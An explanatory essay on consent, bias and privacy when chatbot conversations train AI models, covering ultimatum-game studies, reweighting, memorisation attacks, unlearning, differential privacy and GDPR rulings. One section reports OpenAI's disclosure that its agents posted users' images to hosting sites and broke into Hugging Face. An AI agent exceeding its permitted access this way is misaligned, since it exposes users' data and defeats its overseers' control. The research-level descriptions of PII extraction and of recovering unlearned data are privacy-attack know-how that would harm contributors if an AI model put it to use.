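The calculations so far are based on the assumption that people write the same things whether or not they know about training. Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have tested that assumption in experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject very low offers.

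In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people accept or reject 24 proposals for splitting $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person, with offers from $1 to $6. About half the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and saw a reminder and a picture of a webcam in every round. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, but the two groups' responses to fair offers didn't differ. In a second experiment, people did the same when only strangers would meet the AI.

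In a later paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), the team extended this to five experiments. People again gave up money to train a fairer AI, whether or not they could benefit. Some played again after the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not, apparently out of habit.

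In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that participants may just have followed their natural dislike of unfair offers, without planning to teach the AI good values. A later experiment supports this. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told people that the AI would learn how to respond to proposals, including ones they might make themselves. A selfish planner would accept low offers so that the AI would learn to do the same, but people still rejected them.

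*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) asked for consent the way a company would, which none of those experiments had done. The study aimed to separate three possible causes of a change in the data: people who consent may differ from those who don't, people may act differently just because they know about training, or they may do so only after reading how the training works.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether participants could opt in to AI training and whether they could read how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. The second experiment compared a brief explanation with a detailed one. People spent about the same time on both, and their behaviour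 changed by similar amounts.

The prominence of the notice could explain much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the earlier papers, in which telling people about training was enough to change what they did. In the 2023 version, Treiman and colleagues reminded people in every round, whereas the new experiment let people skip the details. Most chatbot users are more like the people in the new experiment, because they click past a notice once, perhaps months before they type anything interesting. A permanent banner above the chat, like the one in the ShareLM extension, is closer to the webcam.

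Treiman and colleagues conclude that informing people changes the data only when they engage with the information. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people chose whether to read it. Those who chose to read about AI training may already care more about fairness, and might have rejected more low offers anyway. The second experiment varied the length of the text, but people still chose how much attention to give it, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. The cleanest test would randomly require some people to read the information.

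Whichever explanation is right, the dataset mixes people who read the notice with people who didn't, and a developer who doesn't record who read it can't tell them apart. The mixture may barely affect averages. In an invented example, 10% of people read the notice and reject unfair offers 20 percentage points more often than the rest, which raises the overall rejection rate by only two points. But a consent process that informed people properly would have many more readers, so it could change the data more than one that informed them poorly.

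Whether such changes are a problem depends on what the data is for. Treiman's team treats them as a problem for developers who want unbiased data, and a company studying how people normally use a chatbot does want them to act normally. But a company training a reward model wants to know which answers people think are good, and people's choices might be a better guide to that when they know a machine will copy them.

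### From a money game to a chatbot

In the ultimatum game, every choice is about fairness and takes a second or two. Mistakes also cost very little. In the first experiment of 2023, participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. Marta has more at stake when she asks whether she can take ibuprofen. If she changes her question to teach the model something, she might get a worse answer about the risk to her kidneys.

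For this reason, the results probably apply better to ratings than to questions. Clicking thumbs-down on a rude or unfair reply is quite like rejecting a low offer, since the user judges something the machine has done and loses little by being strict. A user who knows that ratings train the model might give a thumbs-down to answers she would otherwise have ignored.

People who ask a chatbot questions are more likely to react to a notice by leaving things out. If Marta learned that staff might read her chats, she might describe her kidney disease without uploading the letter, or ask her pharmacist instead. The ultimatum game can't measure this because its participants have nothing to hide. The effect could be larger than the one Treiman's team found, or close to zero if people forget the notice once they have a problem to solve.

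Some people will also train a system badly on purpose. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to be racist, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Most chatbot users don't intend to do this, but Tay shows that knowing about training doesn't make everyone fairer.

### Correcting for the people who are missing

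The usual remedy for a skewed sample is reweighting. The developer gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the dataset. In the invented opt-in case, each cautious contributor would get a weight of 20 / 4.8, or 4.2, and everyone else a weight of 0.84. If the cautious contributors are typical of all cautious users, this raises the estimate for health chats from 11% to the correct 14%.

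Weighting makes estimates less precise because it gives a few people much more weight than others. With a million users, 84,000 would have opted in. After weighting, their data would give about as much precision as an evenly weighted sample of 56,000 people, a loss that a large company can tolerate.

Reweighting has a more serious problem: the cautious people who opt in probably aren't typical of their group. They may well be its least cautious members, or people with nothing sensitive in their chats. Suppose only 12% of their chats are about health, compared with 30% for the group as a whole. Weighting them up by 4.2 would then give an estimate of 10.4%, hardly better than the unweighted 10.1%. The correction assumes that, within each recorded group, people who agree are like people who refuse. If people refuse because of something the company hasn't recorded, such as an illness or a bad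 experience with a data leak, the weights can't correct for it.

Sometimes a group is missing entirely from the data of people who consented, and weighting can't correct for that. Macleod and Watt (2008), in *The impact of consent on observational research*, went back to a study of women with breast cancer whose records they had originally used without needing consent. When they included only the women who later consented, the dataset had no information about women whose cancer was already locally advanced or had spread when they first saw a doctor.

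Selection models are more ambitious. The best known, by the economist James Heckman, first estimates each person's chance of taking part and then uses it to correct the result:

expected outcome among donors = what their recorded traits predict + ρ × σ × λ

Here λ is larger for people whose recorded traits made them unlikely to donate. If such a person donates anyway, something unrecorded probably led them to. The model estimates how strongly that unrecorded influence is correlated with the outcome (ρ) and multiplies it by the size of the outcome's unexplained variation (σ). If ρ is zero, no correction is needed. In principle, the model can therefore allow for unmeasured traits.

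In practice, a statistical correction for who chooses to donate needs a variable that affects whether people donate but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Without one, the correction relies heavily on the assumption that unrecorded influences follow a bell curve, which is hard to check from the data.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model to correct their well-being results for differences between people who donated their chats and people who didn't. They predicted who would donate from age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used Character.AI. The method needs a variable that affects donating but doesn't directly affect well-being, and all four of these traits also appear in their main model of well-being. They also left out intensity of use, willingness to confide and well-being itself, even though their own comparison had linked all three to donating. The correction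 was better than none, but it's hard to be confident that it worked.

A company could do much better by randomising part of its request. The random bonuses in the Amazon experiment by Berke's team suited this purpose because they changed who shared their data but couldn't have changed what people had already bought. A chatbot company could send a second reminder to a random half of the users who hadn't answered. If the people who agreed only after the reminder had very different chats from those who agreed at once, the company would have good reason to think the people still missing from the data were different too.

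Looking at the refusers' chats, which the company often still stores, would be simpler, but it may be exactly what they refused. In Geneva, for example, hospital policy kept Bosmani and colleagues from using the records of the 2,761 patients who had actively said no, so they could compare signers only with people who hadn't replied. Tazare and colleagues had only totals by age, sex and area for people who had opted out, and concluded that researchers can't measure or correct the effect of opt-outs with the available data.

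The Dutch code of conduct for health researchers, as de Man and colleagues describe it, lets them proceed without patients' consent if asking would produce a low or selective response that they couldn't correct for. The research must be in the public interest, and patients can still object. A chatbot company would find it much harder to argue that training its next model qualifies for such an exception.

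### Don't developers resample anyway?

A developer might reply that this matters little, because nobody trains on logs in the proportions in which they arrive. Companies sample their logs first, as Meta does, and can add examples where the model is weak. If 11% of the logs are about health and the developer wants 20%, it can select more health logs.

This is a good objection. A training set, unlike an opinion poll, doesn't need to match the population. Models also learn most of their facts from other sources. A chatbot can warn that ibuprofen is risky for people with kidney disease even if every kidney patient opted out, because the warning is in many medical texts. Resampling probably removes most of the harm for topics and languages that a company can recognise and has enough examples of.

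A developer can resample only the chats it has and can recognise. If patients who upload hospital letters refuse to share their chats, the developer can double the number of health chats without adding any from them. The dataset would then look balanced by topic, although most of its health questions would come from healthy people asking about vitamins.

Ratings are even harder to repair. Suppose cautious users dislike being asked for personal details by a chatbot, while other users find it helpful. Under the invented opt-in, cautious users supply only 4.8% of the ratings, so a reward model would learn to score asking for details highly. Balancing the topics wouldn't change this, because the same mix of people would be rating each topic. To correct for it, the developer would have to know which users were cautious, and those users have probably told it the least about themselves. Small groups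 of raters can matter, as Peng's team found with the users who gave low ratings to proper refusals.

The best argument for worrying less is that nobody seems to have shown that the way of asking for consent harms a finished chatbot. No public experiment appears to have compared a model trained on opt-in logs with one trained on opt-out logs, using the same users and the same amount of data. A large company could run this experiment fairly easily. It would show new users one of two consent screens at random, train a small reward model on each group's ratings, and test both models against the judgements of people recruited separately, including some who always refuse consent. The Australian vaccination researchers did the first step by letter with 1,129 mothers.

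## What contributors risk and what withdrawal can undo

A person deciding whether to let her conversation log be used for training probably cares more about what could happen to it and whether she could withdraw it than about how representative the dataset is.

The most common risk is longer storage, which gives hackers, courts and the company's own staff more time to reach a log. If users agree to training, Anthropic stores their chats for five years unless they delete them sooner. Some traces can outlast the chat, and Christakis found that safety scores may be kept for seven years.

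People may also read the log. All five providers that Christakis studied reserve the right to have people read chats, but only Gemini displayed a warning in its interface. Christakis argues that a warning can't fix the problem while the product keeps encouraging people to confide in it. He suggests that companies tell users when a conversation goes to a reviewer, where feasible, or give them a record of who has had access, so that Marta would at least know someone had opened her hospital letter.

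### How a model memorises a chat

Memorisation means that a model retains specific training text and can later reproduce it. Fine-tuning on thousands of replies about painkillers mostly teaches a model general patterns. But no general pattern predicts a particular person's phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting it by storing a link between the number and the surrounding words, which repetition strengthens.

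Standard fine-tuning trains the model to produce the chatbot's replies and uses the user's messages only as context. Marta's letter is therefore safer if the chatbot only told her to avoid ibuprofen than if it drafted an email to her consultant that included her name and date of birth.

Furukawa and Oprea tested cases like that email in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026). They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave the askers invented identities, and added tasks that needed personal details, such as editing a message to a doctor. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on these conversations, then played an attacker who knows someone's name and tries to learn their other personal details. The attacker starts a sentence about the person and ranks possible endings by their probability under the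 model. The table shows how often the right answer was among the top 50 guesses for the medical conversations.

| Detail sought | What the attacker knows | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Name | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | Name | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| City | Name and the redacted conversation | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Date of birth | Name | 0% | 0.2% |

The "before" column matters because many email addresses are easy to guess from a name. Fifty guesses is also a lot, and the attacker wouldn't know which one was right. When the attacker had only a name and five guesses, email recovery rose from 2.5% to 4.6%.

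Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning did not raise email recovery in a smaller model, but raised it by about 5 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 14 points in one twice that size. Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, and email recovery within 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%.

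The risk to one chat among millions used to train a consumer chatbot is probably lower than these experiments suggest. The datasets were small, the model saw each conversation several times, the personal details appeared in the replies by design, and the attack needs word probabilities that an ordinary chat window doesn't show. The experiments more closely resemble a clinic or law firm fine-tuning its own assistant on a few thousand client conversations.

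Booking assistants can leak more. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of bot that writes a short summary of what the customer wants at every turn, including details such as the restaurant, time and phone number. Training teaches the bot to produce these summaries, and one phone number can appear in several of them. The researchers generated many candidate summaries and picked those most likely to come from the training data. At best, 67% of the individual details they picked were real, as were 26% of the complete summaries. When the attacker already had part of a summary, the best results were 100% for individual details and just over 70% for complete summaries. These figures are the share of the attacker's picks that were correct, not the share of customers exposed. The attack couldn't recover customers'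 own words, because the bots never learned to produce them.

*Hubble* (2025) describes models whose developers deliberately put chat histories into the training data. The models memorised the chats but couldn't meaningfully infer the participants' underlying profiles. This is reassuring for someone whose chats only hint at an illness, but less so for Marta, whose letter names her diagnosis.

Memorised details can also become easier to extract after they seem to have faded. In *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six small models first learned the email addresses of real people from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Further training on unrelated text made the addresses harder to recover. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own guesses at names and addresses, without any correct answers, and recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one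 comparison it rose from 42% to 63%, while a matched model that had never seen the addresses didn't improve. The attack was much weaker when the addresses were random. It also requires the ability to fine-tune the model, so it matters most for models that anyone can download.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

A log can also leak from the company's systems without a model memorising it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found 53 cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reports that the agents sent the data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. This was the first publicly known incident of the company's agents mishandling user data.

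In *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI said "this is not an appropriate use of this data". The company said that the links to the images were not publicly listed, that hosting companies had removed most of them, and that it was trying to get the rest taken down. It also said that the leaks happened before it added new safeguards in response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in in July.

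The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users, each with possibly several images. The news agency AFP asked whether sensitive information had leaked and got no immediate answer.

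News reports also differed in how they described the users' consent. Mills wrote that they "had not opted out" of training, and The Brussels Times that they "had agreed" to it. Because training is on by default in ChatGPT, either phrase could describe someone who had never seen the setting.

OpenAI had removed account details from the data and run a privacy filter that takes out names, contact details and account numbers. These steps could still leave a recognisable face or living room in a photo. They also left OpenAI unable, it said, to link the images back to user accounts, so it presumably couldn't notify the people affected.

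No consent screen had described this risk. ChatGPT's setting is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", and the policies behind such settings cover the company's planned uses of chats and which people may read them. Neither covers an agent posting a user's photo on another website. OpenAI probably didn't foresee it. Two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, the company was still finding earlier incidents in its records and expected the review to take months more. The risk is also fairly new, because a model needs internet access to send a training image somewhere, and older models could only learn from the image.

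The known risk to any one person is tiny, with fifty-three cases among hundreds of millions of users, although OpenAI hadn't finished looking. But OpenAI now knows about a risk it didn't mention when it collected the images, and it should disclose that risk beside the toggle.

### What a company can undo, and when

Suppose Marta decides she doesn't want the company to train on her hospital letter. If the company hasn't used the log yet, it can delete the log, and no model will learn from it. If the log is already in a training dataset, the company has to find every copy, including any it gave to outside reviewers. Once a training run has started, the company may let it finish, as Anthropic does.

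Once a model has been trained on Marta's log, withdrawing consent can only keep the log out of the training data for future models. If the company has released the existing model for download, other people can keep running it indefinitely. Future models may also retain some information from her log, because companies sometimes build a new model from an old one or train it on the old one's replies.

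The only sure way to remove Marta's influence is to retrain the model without her log. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this computationally infeasible for large language models. That is clearly right if a company has to start from scratch for each request, but many logs are used only in fine-tuning, which comes after the initial training on web text and takes much less computation. A company that kept a copy of its model from before it added any chats could collect a few months of withdrawals and redo only the later stages. This would still be expensive, and Marta would have to wait for the next retraining.

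### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by altering the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Many methods do roughly the reverse of fine-tuning. They adjust the model to increase

(average error on the data to forget) − λ × (average damage to everything else)

where λ sets how much the developer cares about keeping the model useful. Other methods leave the model alone and change only the prompts it receives or how it picks its words, so the information is still inside.

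Hu and colleagues tested five methods of the first kind. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, trained a model to memorise these details, and then made it unlearn some of them. After one method, the model usually produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But unlearning had pushed the correct letters and digits to the bottom of the model's rankings, so the researchers could recover up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes by picking the lowest-ranked letter or digit at each step.

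The attack needs access to the model's internal scores, which ordinary users don't have, and 97% was the worst result. But a method that hides a postcode by ranking it last does not delete it.

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning by accident. Companies often compress models by storing their numbers less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. In *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026), one unlearning method had cut a model's accuracy on the material to be forgotten to 3%, but compressing the model to 4 bits per number raised it to 26%. Compression to 8 bits did not undo the unlearning. Khan and Sohel tested seven existing methods, and none combined strong forgetting, usefulness and resistance to compression. Their own method resisted compression, but accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell below 5%, compared with about 50% for most of the others.

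This problem may be limited to some settings. Khan and Sohel saw the effect when the fine-tuning was stored in a small add-on to the model, but not when they merged the add-on into the model before 4-bit compression. Hu's team found that compression recovered little of their private data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a newer method whose effects mostly survived compression to 4 bits. Verbatim recall of forgotten news articles rose by just under 5 points on a 100-point scale, and recall of forgotten books didn't rise. Explicit unlearning also sharply weakened the attack that Li and colleagues used to recover email addresses.

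Unlearning is therefore worth doing when a company discovers that its model repeats someone's phone number, but companies shouldn't describe it to contributors as deletion. If they want to promise more, they could publish stress tests. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, describes three: compressing the model, retraining it briefly on related material, and searching its internal state for the information it was supposed to forget. The retraining test needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on the data, since any model can learn something new if it trains for long enough.

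### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled people about face recognition, which was on by default for most of them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. Europe's joint board of data protection regulators wrote in December 2024 that authorities could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if deletion was proportionate.

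These orders respond to a company's wrongdoing, so they wouldn't help Marta if she had validly agreed and then changed her mind. A regulator would also find it much harder to justify deleting a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use than a feature in a photo app. The threat of deletion probably does more good before training, when it gives companies a reason to check that they are allowed to use the data.

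### When nobody can find the donor's log

Donated logs can also become impossible to withdraw once nobody knows whose they are. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 US undergraduates used ChatGPT. The students donated their full chat histories, including 10,536 messages, for $10, plus up to $10 more for referring friends. The consent form gave them the right to withdraw at any time, but it explained that the researchers couldn't delete a donated history on request because they kept no link between the student and the data.

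The researchers collected email addresses only to pay people, stored them separately, and replaced each one with a scrambled code after payment. They plan to release the de-identified dataset after further checks. In practice, a student could leave the study but couldn't take back the chats, even before publication.

The team was open about this, and anonymity does protect a student who wrote about mental health. But each student's chats are still grouped under a user ID, and their content may reveal who wrote them. A roommate might recognise a student from details in the published history, even though the researchers couldn't find that history if the student asked them to delete it.

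A withdrawal code could solve much of this problem. When a student uploads a history, the website could display a long random code and store the same code with the data, without recording who received it. A student who changed their mind could send the code from any email address, and the team would delete the matching history. Unlike a list of names and codes, this wouldn't create a file that could identify everyone if it leaked. Students who lost their codes couldn't withdraw. Deleting a history also wouldn't remove copies that others had already downloaded, so the team should wait a few months before publishing.

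### Redaction

Redaction is the most common protection, and it works best on details with a fixed format. Furukawa and Oprea ran Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, on their invented conversations before fine-tuning. It found email addresses fairly easily but missed nearly half of the mentions of locations. It also removed harmless text, masking some medication quantities as dates of birth because they looked like dates. If it masked the lisinopril dose in Marta's chat, it would delete a useful medical fact and might leave her city in place.

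Redaction also made the model worse at some tasks. It scored only slightly lower on general measures of quality, but when a task needed personal details that the user had supplied, such as editing an email, the model trained on redacted chats often wrote a placeholder like "PERSON" instead of the name. Its replies had no placeholders in 64% of these medical tasks and 85% of the legal ones, compared with 100% for the model trained on the original chats. Replacing real names with realistic fake ones might avoid this, but it wouldn't help with the details that the redaction tool missed.

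Redacting each chat separately also misses what a person's chats reveal together. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health information in ChatGPT, describes how the chatbot's memory feature combines locations, medical conditions and personal characteristics from different chats into one identifying profile. A training dataset that groups chats by person could allow similar profiling.

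### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. Imagine that a company trains one model with Marta's logs and another without them, using the same randomised procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every possible set of results,

P(result with Marta's logs) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the probabilities can be, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure.

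Suppose a model that never saw Marta's chats has a 1% chance of guessing her consultant's name. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including her chats could raise this to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives no useful upper limit, though the model may still leak very little.

To get this guarantee, the developer limits how far each contributor can shift the model in any training step, then adds random noise to mask the remaining influence. This makes the model worse, because the noise also hides useful information in rare chats, perhaps including those about unusual illnesses. According to Furukawa and Oprea, earlier work found that usefulness dropped substantially at the levels of privacy needed to protect personal details. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and reported that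 it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Applying the method only to fine-tuning on chats might harm performance less, since the model would already have learned most of its skills.

Developers also have to decide whether the guarantee covers one chat or one person. The ChatGPT users in the study by Karnam's team donated an average of 461 conversations each. If each conversation gets a strong guarantee of ε = 0.1, the guarantee for someone with 461 of them weakens to ε = 46.1, which is worthless. Contributors need a guarantee that covers each person, which requires more noise.

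With a strong guarantee for each person, the finished model would be nearly the same as if Marta had never contributed, so late withdrawal would matter much less. The guarantee would provide in advance, with a mathematical proof, much of what unlearning tries to achieve afterwards. But it covers only what comes out of training, so it wouldn't stop a reviewer from reading her letter or an agent from posting it online.

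### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes that chatbots offer a clearly labelled "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive conversations, such as those about health. It would allow no training or advertising, strictly limit storage and keep human review to a minimum. Anything the chatbot remembered to personalise its answers would stay separate from the user's other chats. Encryption and similar technical measures would restrict the company's access, so users wouldn't have to rely only on its promises. Existing temporary chats usually stay out of training too, but they still allow some short-term storage and access.

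This is the best of the three protections for Marta's letter, because it deals with storage, human reading and leaks as well as memorisation. Christakis thinks it could be feasible at scale but doesn't prescribe a design, and he says his recommendations still need testing. Companies would have to work out how to detect dangerous use in conversations they can barely see.

People would also have to choose the mode in time. Marta began with a question about a sore knee and had no obvious reason to seal it. The conversation became sensitive when she uploaded the letter, so the chatbot would need to offer the mode at that point and apply it to the earlier messages too.

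If Sealed Mode became popular, companies would lose many of the health conversations that could help them improve medical answers. They could recover some by inviting people to donate a sealed chat when it ends.

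## When the law allows training without consent

In Europe a company can legally train on someone's chats without consent if it has another legal basis, which is a ground for using personal data under data protection law. Companies that offer a training toggle usually take the legal position that they don't need the user's agreement, though a user might assume that leaving the toggle on counts as agreeing.

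### Why an opt-out isn't consent

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of what a person wants, made through a statement or "a clear affirmative action". Its preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to Planet49, an online lottery company, and held that a pre-ticked box didn't give the company valid consent to cookies.

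A user who has never opened the settings page clearly hasn't consented in this sense, and one who clicked "Accept" above a preselected training toggle probably hasn't either.

Companies therefore tend to rely on legitimate interest, which lets them use data without consent if they pass a balancing test. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI providers often do this already, although its legality is contested. People then have a right to object, but they must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can carry on if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh theirs.

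An opt-out toggle that asks for no reasons is more generous than that. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, counts an "unconditional" opt-out offered before training starts as an extra safeguard that can help a company pass the balancing test (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024). Christakis found that a single thumbs-up can override the opt-out at two companies, which makes it hard to call unconditional.

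The EDPB points out that the GDPR doesn't rank the legal bases, so consent has no priority over legitimate interest. But under the board's earlier guidance, a company that asks for consent can't switch to legitimate interest when someone says no.

### The three-step test on Marta's log

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data, and that people's rights don't outweigh that interest.

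The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB says that developing a chatbot to assist users could qualify. Making a chatbot better at spotting when a painkiller is dangerous would easily qualify. "Improving our services" is vaguer, and a company that gives only this reason will find the rest of the test harder to pass.

Necessity is harder to show, because there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose just as effectively. The company doesn't need the header of Marta's letter, her son's name or her date of birth to teach a model about kidneys and ibuprofen. It could invent a case with the same medical facts.

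A chatbot company could also ask its users for permission to train on their conversations. On this point, the EDPB cites a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice observed that the Dutch tennis association could have asked its members before selling their details to sponsors. Asking is even easier for a chatbot company, since its users open the app every week.

The company's best reply is that asking for consent wouldn't work as well, because fewer people would opt in and they would differ from its users as a whole. The Australian vaccination study gives this some support. But the company would need evidence that training only on those people's conversations would make its model worse, and nobody seems to have published any.

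In the balancing step, regulators look at how sensitive the data is, what could happen to it, and whether people could reasonably expect its use for training. Marta gave her letter directly to the company, which could have told her about training at that point. The EDPB warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean people can expect it. In the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, most users didn't know they could refuse training.

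In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could in principle be a legitimate interest. It doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Facebook's data use and how little users could expect it, particularly if the user was a child. The case mainly concerned data from outside Facebook, so a chatbot company that uses chats from its own service has a stronger case.

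The consultant and the son also create a difficulty for the company, because they have the same rights as Marta but nobody showed them a notice or a toggle.

A company could probably meet the legal test for training on ordinary chats without consent if it told users plainly about the training, let them refuse before it began, and removed names properly. The EDPB suggests a few more measures, such as waiting between collecting the data and using it, so that people have time to object.

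### The problem of health data

Article 9 of the GDPR is a separate obstacle to training on Marta's letter. It prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that a person has obviously made public, which excludes private chats.

The log contains other health data besides the letter. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that a customer's order for medicines from an online pharmacy counts as health data, even if the medicines don't need a prescription. A woman who asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with lisinopril probably reveals at least as much about her health.

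Under the court's 2023 Facebook judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. A company with millions of chats could filter out the health conversations, but every filter misses some. Taken literally, the rule could make it unlawful to train on almost any large collection of chats without explicit consent. Regulators haven't enforced it that way, and the EDPB left Article 9 out of its opinion.

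### Decisions about chats

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has taken the strongest action against training on chats. On 30 March 2023, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with getting OpenAI to publish a privacy notice, add an age check and let people opt out of training within weeks.

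In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained on users' data without first identifying an appropriate legal basis. That finding doesn't rule out legitimate interest as a basis for such training. The fine also covered other matters, including OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 fault.

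A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company's lead regulator is the one in the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's regulator formally recognised it in February 2024, nine months before the fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the case should have moved to Ireland at that point, even though the alleged violations happened earlier.

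The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, so it didn't decide whether the training was lawful. The Irish regulator could take up that question, but PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* notes that critics have long accused the regulator of being slow with large technology companies. After three years, users still have no ruling on whether OpenAI needed their consent, though they can opt out.

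Regulators outside Europe have been more willing to decide the question. PPC Land reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

South Korea's privacy regulator ruled on a chatbot's training data as early as 2021. The company Scatter Lab ran apps that analysed people's private messages to tell them how their relationships were going, and used billions of those messages to build a chatbot called Lee Luda. Users had accepted a privacy policy that mentioned "developing new services", but the regulator held that this wasn't consent to train a chatbot, because users couldn't have expected that use. It fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, or roughly $92,000.

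The Scatter Lab case involved messages between people rather than chats with an AI, and the company had moved them from one product to a very different one. A user whose ChatGPT conversations train the next ChatGPT should be less surprised. But the ruling is still a useful precedent against relying on a phrase like "improve our services".

The same regulator examined DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, in 2025. New downloads stopped in South Korea for about two months. During the inquiry, DeepSeek added a way to opt out of training on prompts. As in Italy, the regulator's intervention gave users this option but did not make training opt-in.

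### Decisions about public posts

The best-known European ruling in favour of an AI company concerns social media. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In fast-track proceedings, the court found that Meta had a legitimate interest, couldn't have achieved its aim as effectively with less intrusive means, and had reduced the harm by letting people object or make their posts private.

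The ruling is hard to apply to chats because of how the court treated sensitive data. The court thought a user who publicly posted about her own illness had made that information public herself. For other people mentioned in posts, it reasoned that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applied only once they asked Meta to remove their data. Marta told a chatbot about her kidneys in private, so the company couldn't argue that she had made the information public. It might argue that the prohibition doesn't apply to data about her consultant and her son until they ask for its removal, but they'd have to know about the chat before they could ask.

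In June 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator pushed Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection form and more de-identification. In August 2024, the regulator took X to court over training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to permanently stop using them.

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of public posts for AI training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. It objected that people had too little information, that refusing was too difficult, and that children's data was at risk. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the refusal form and exclude accounts of users under 18. Meta could still train without asking people to opt in.

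### The digital omnibus

The European Commission wants to settle the argument about legitimate interest by adding provisions on AI to the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes two relevant parts: Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and a new exception for sensitive data.

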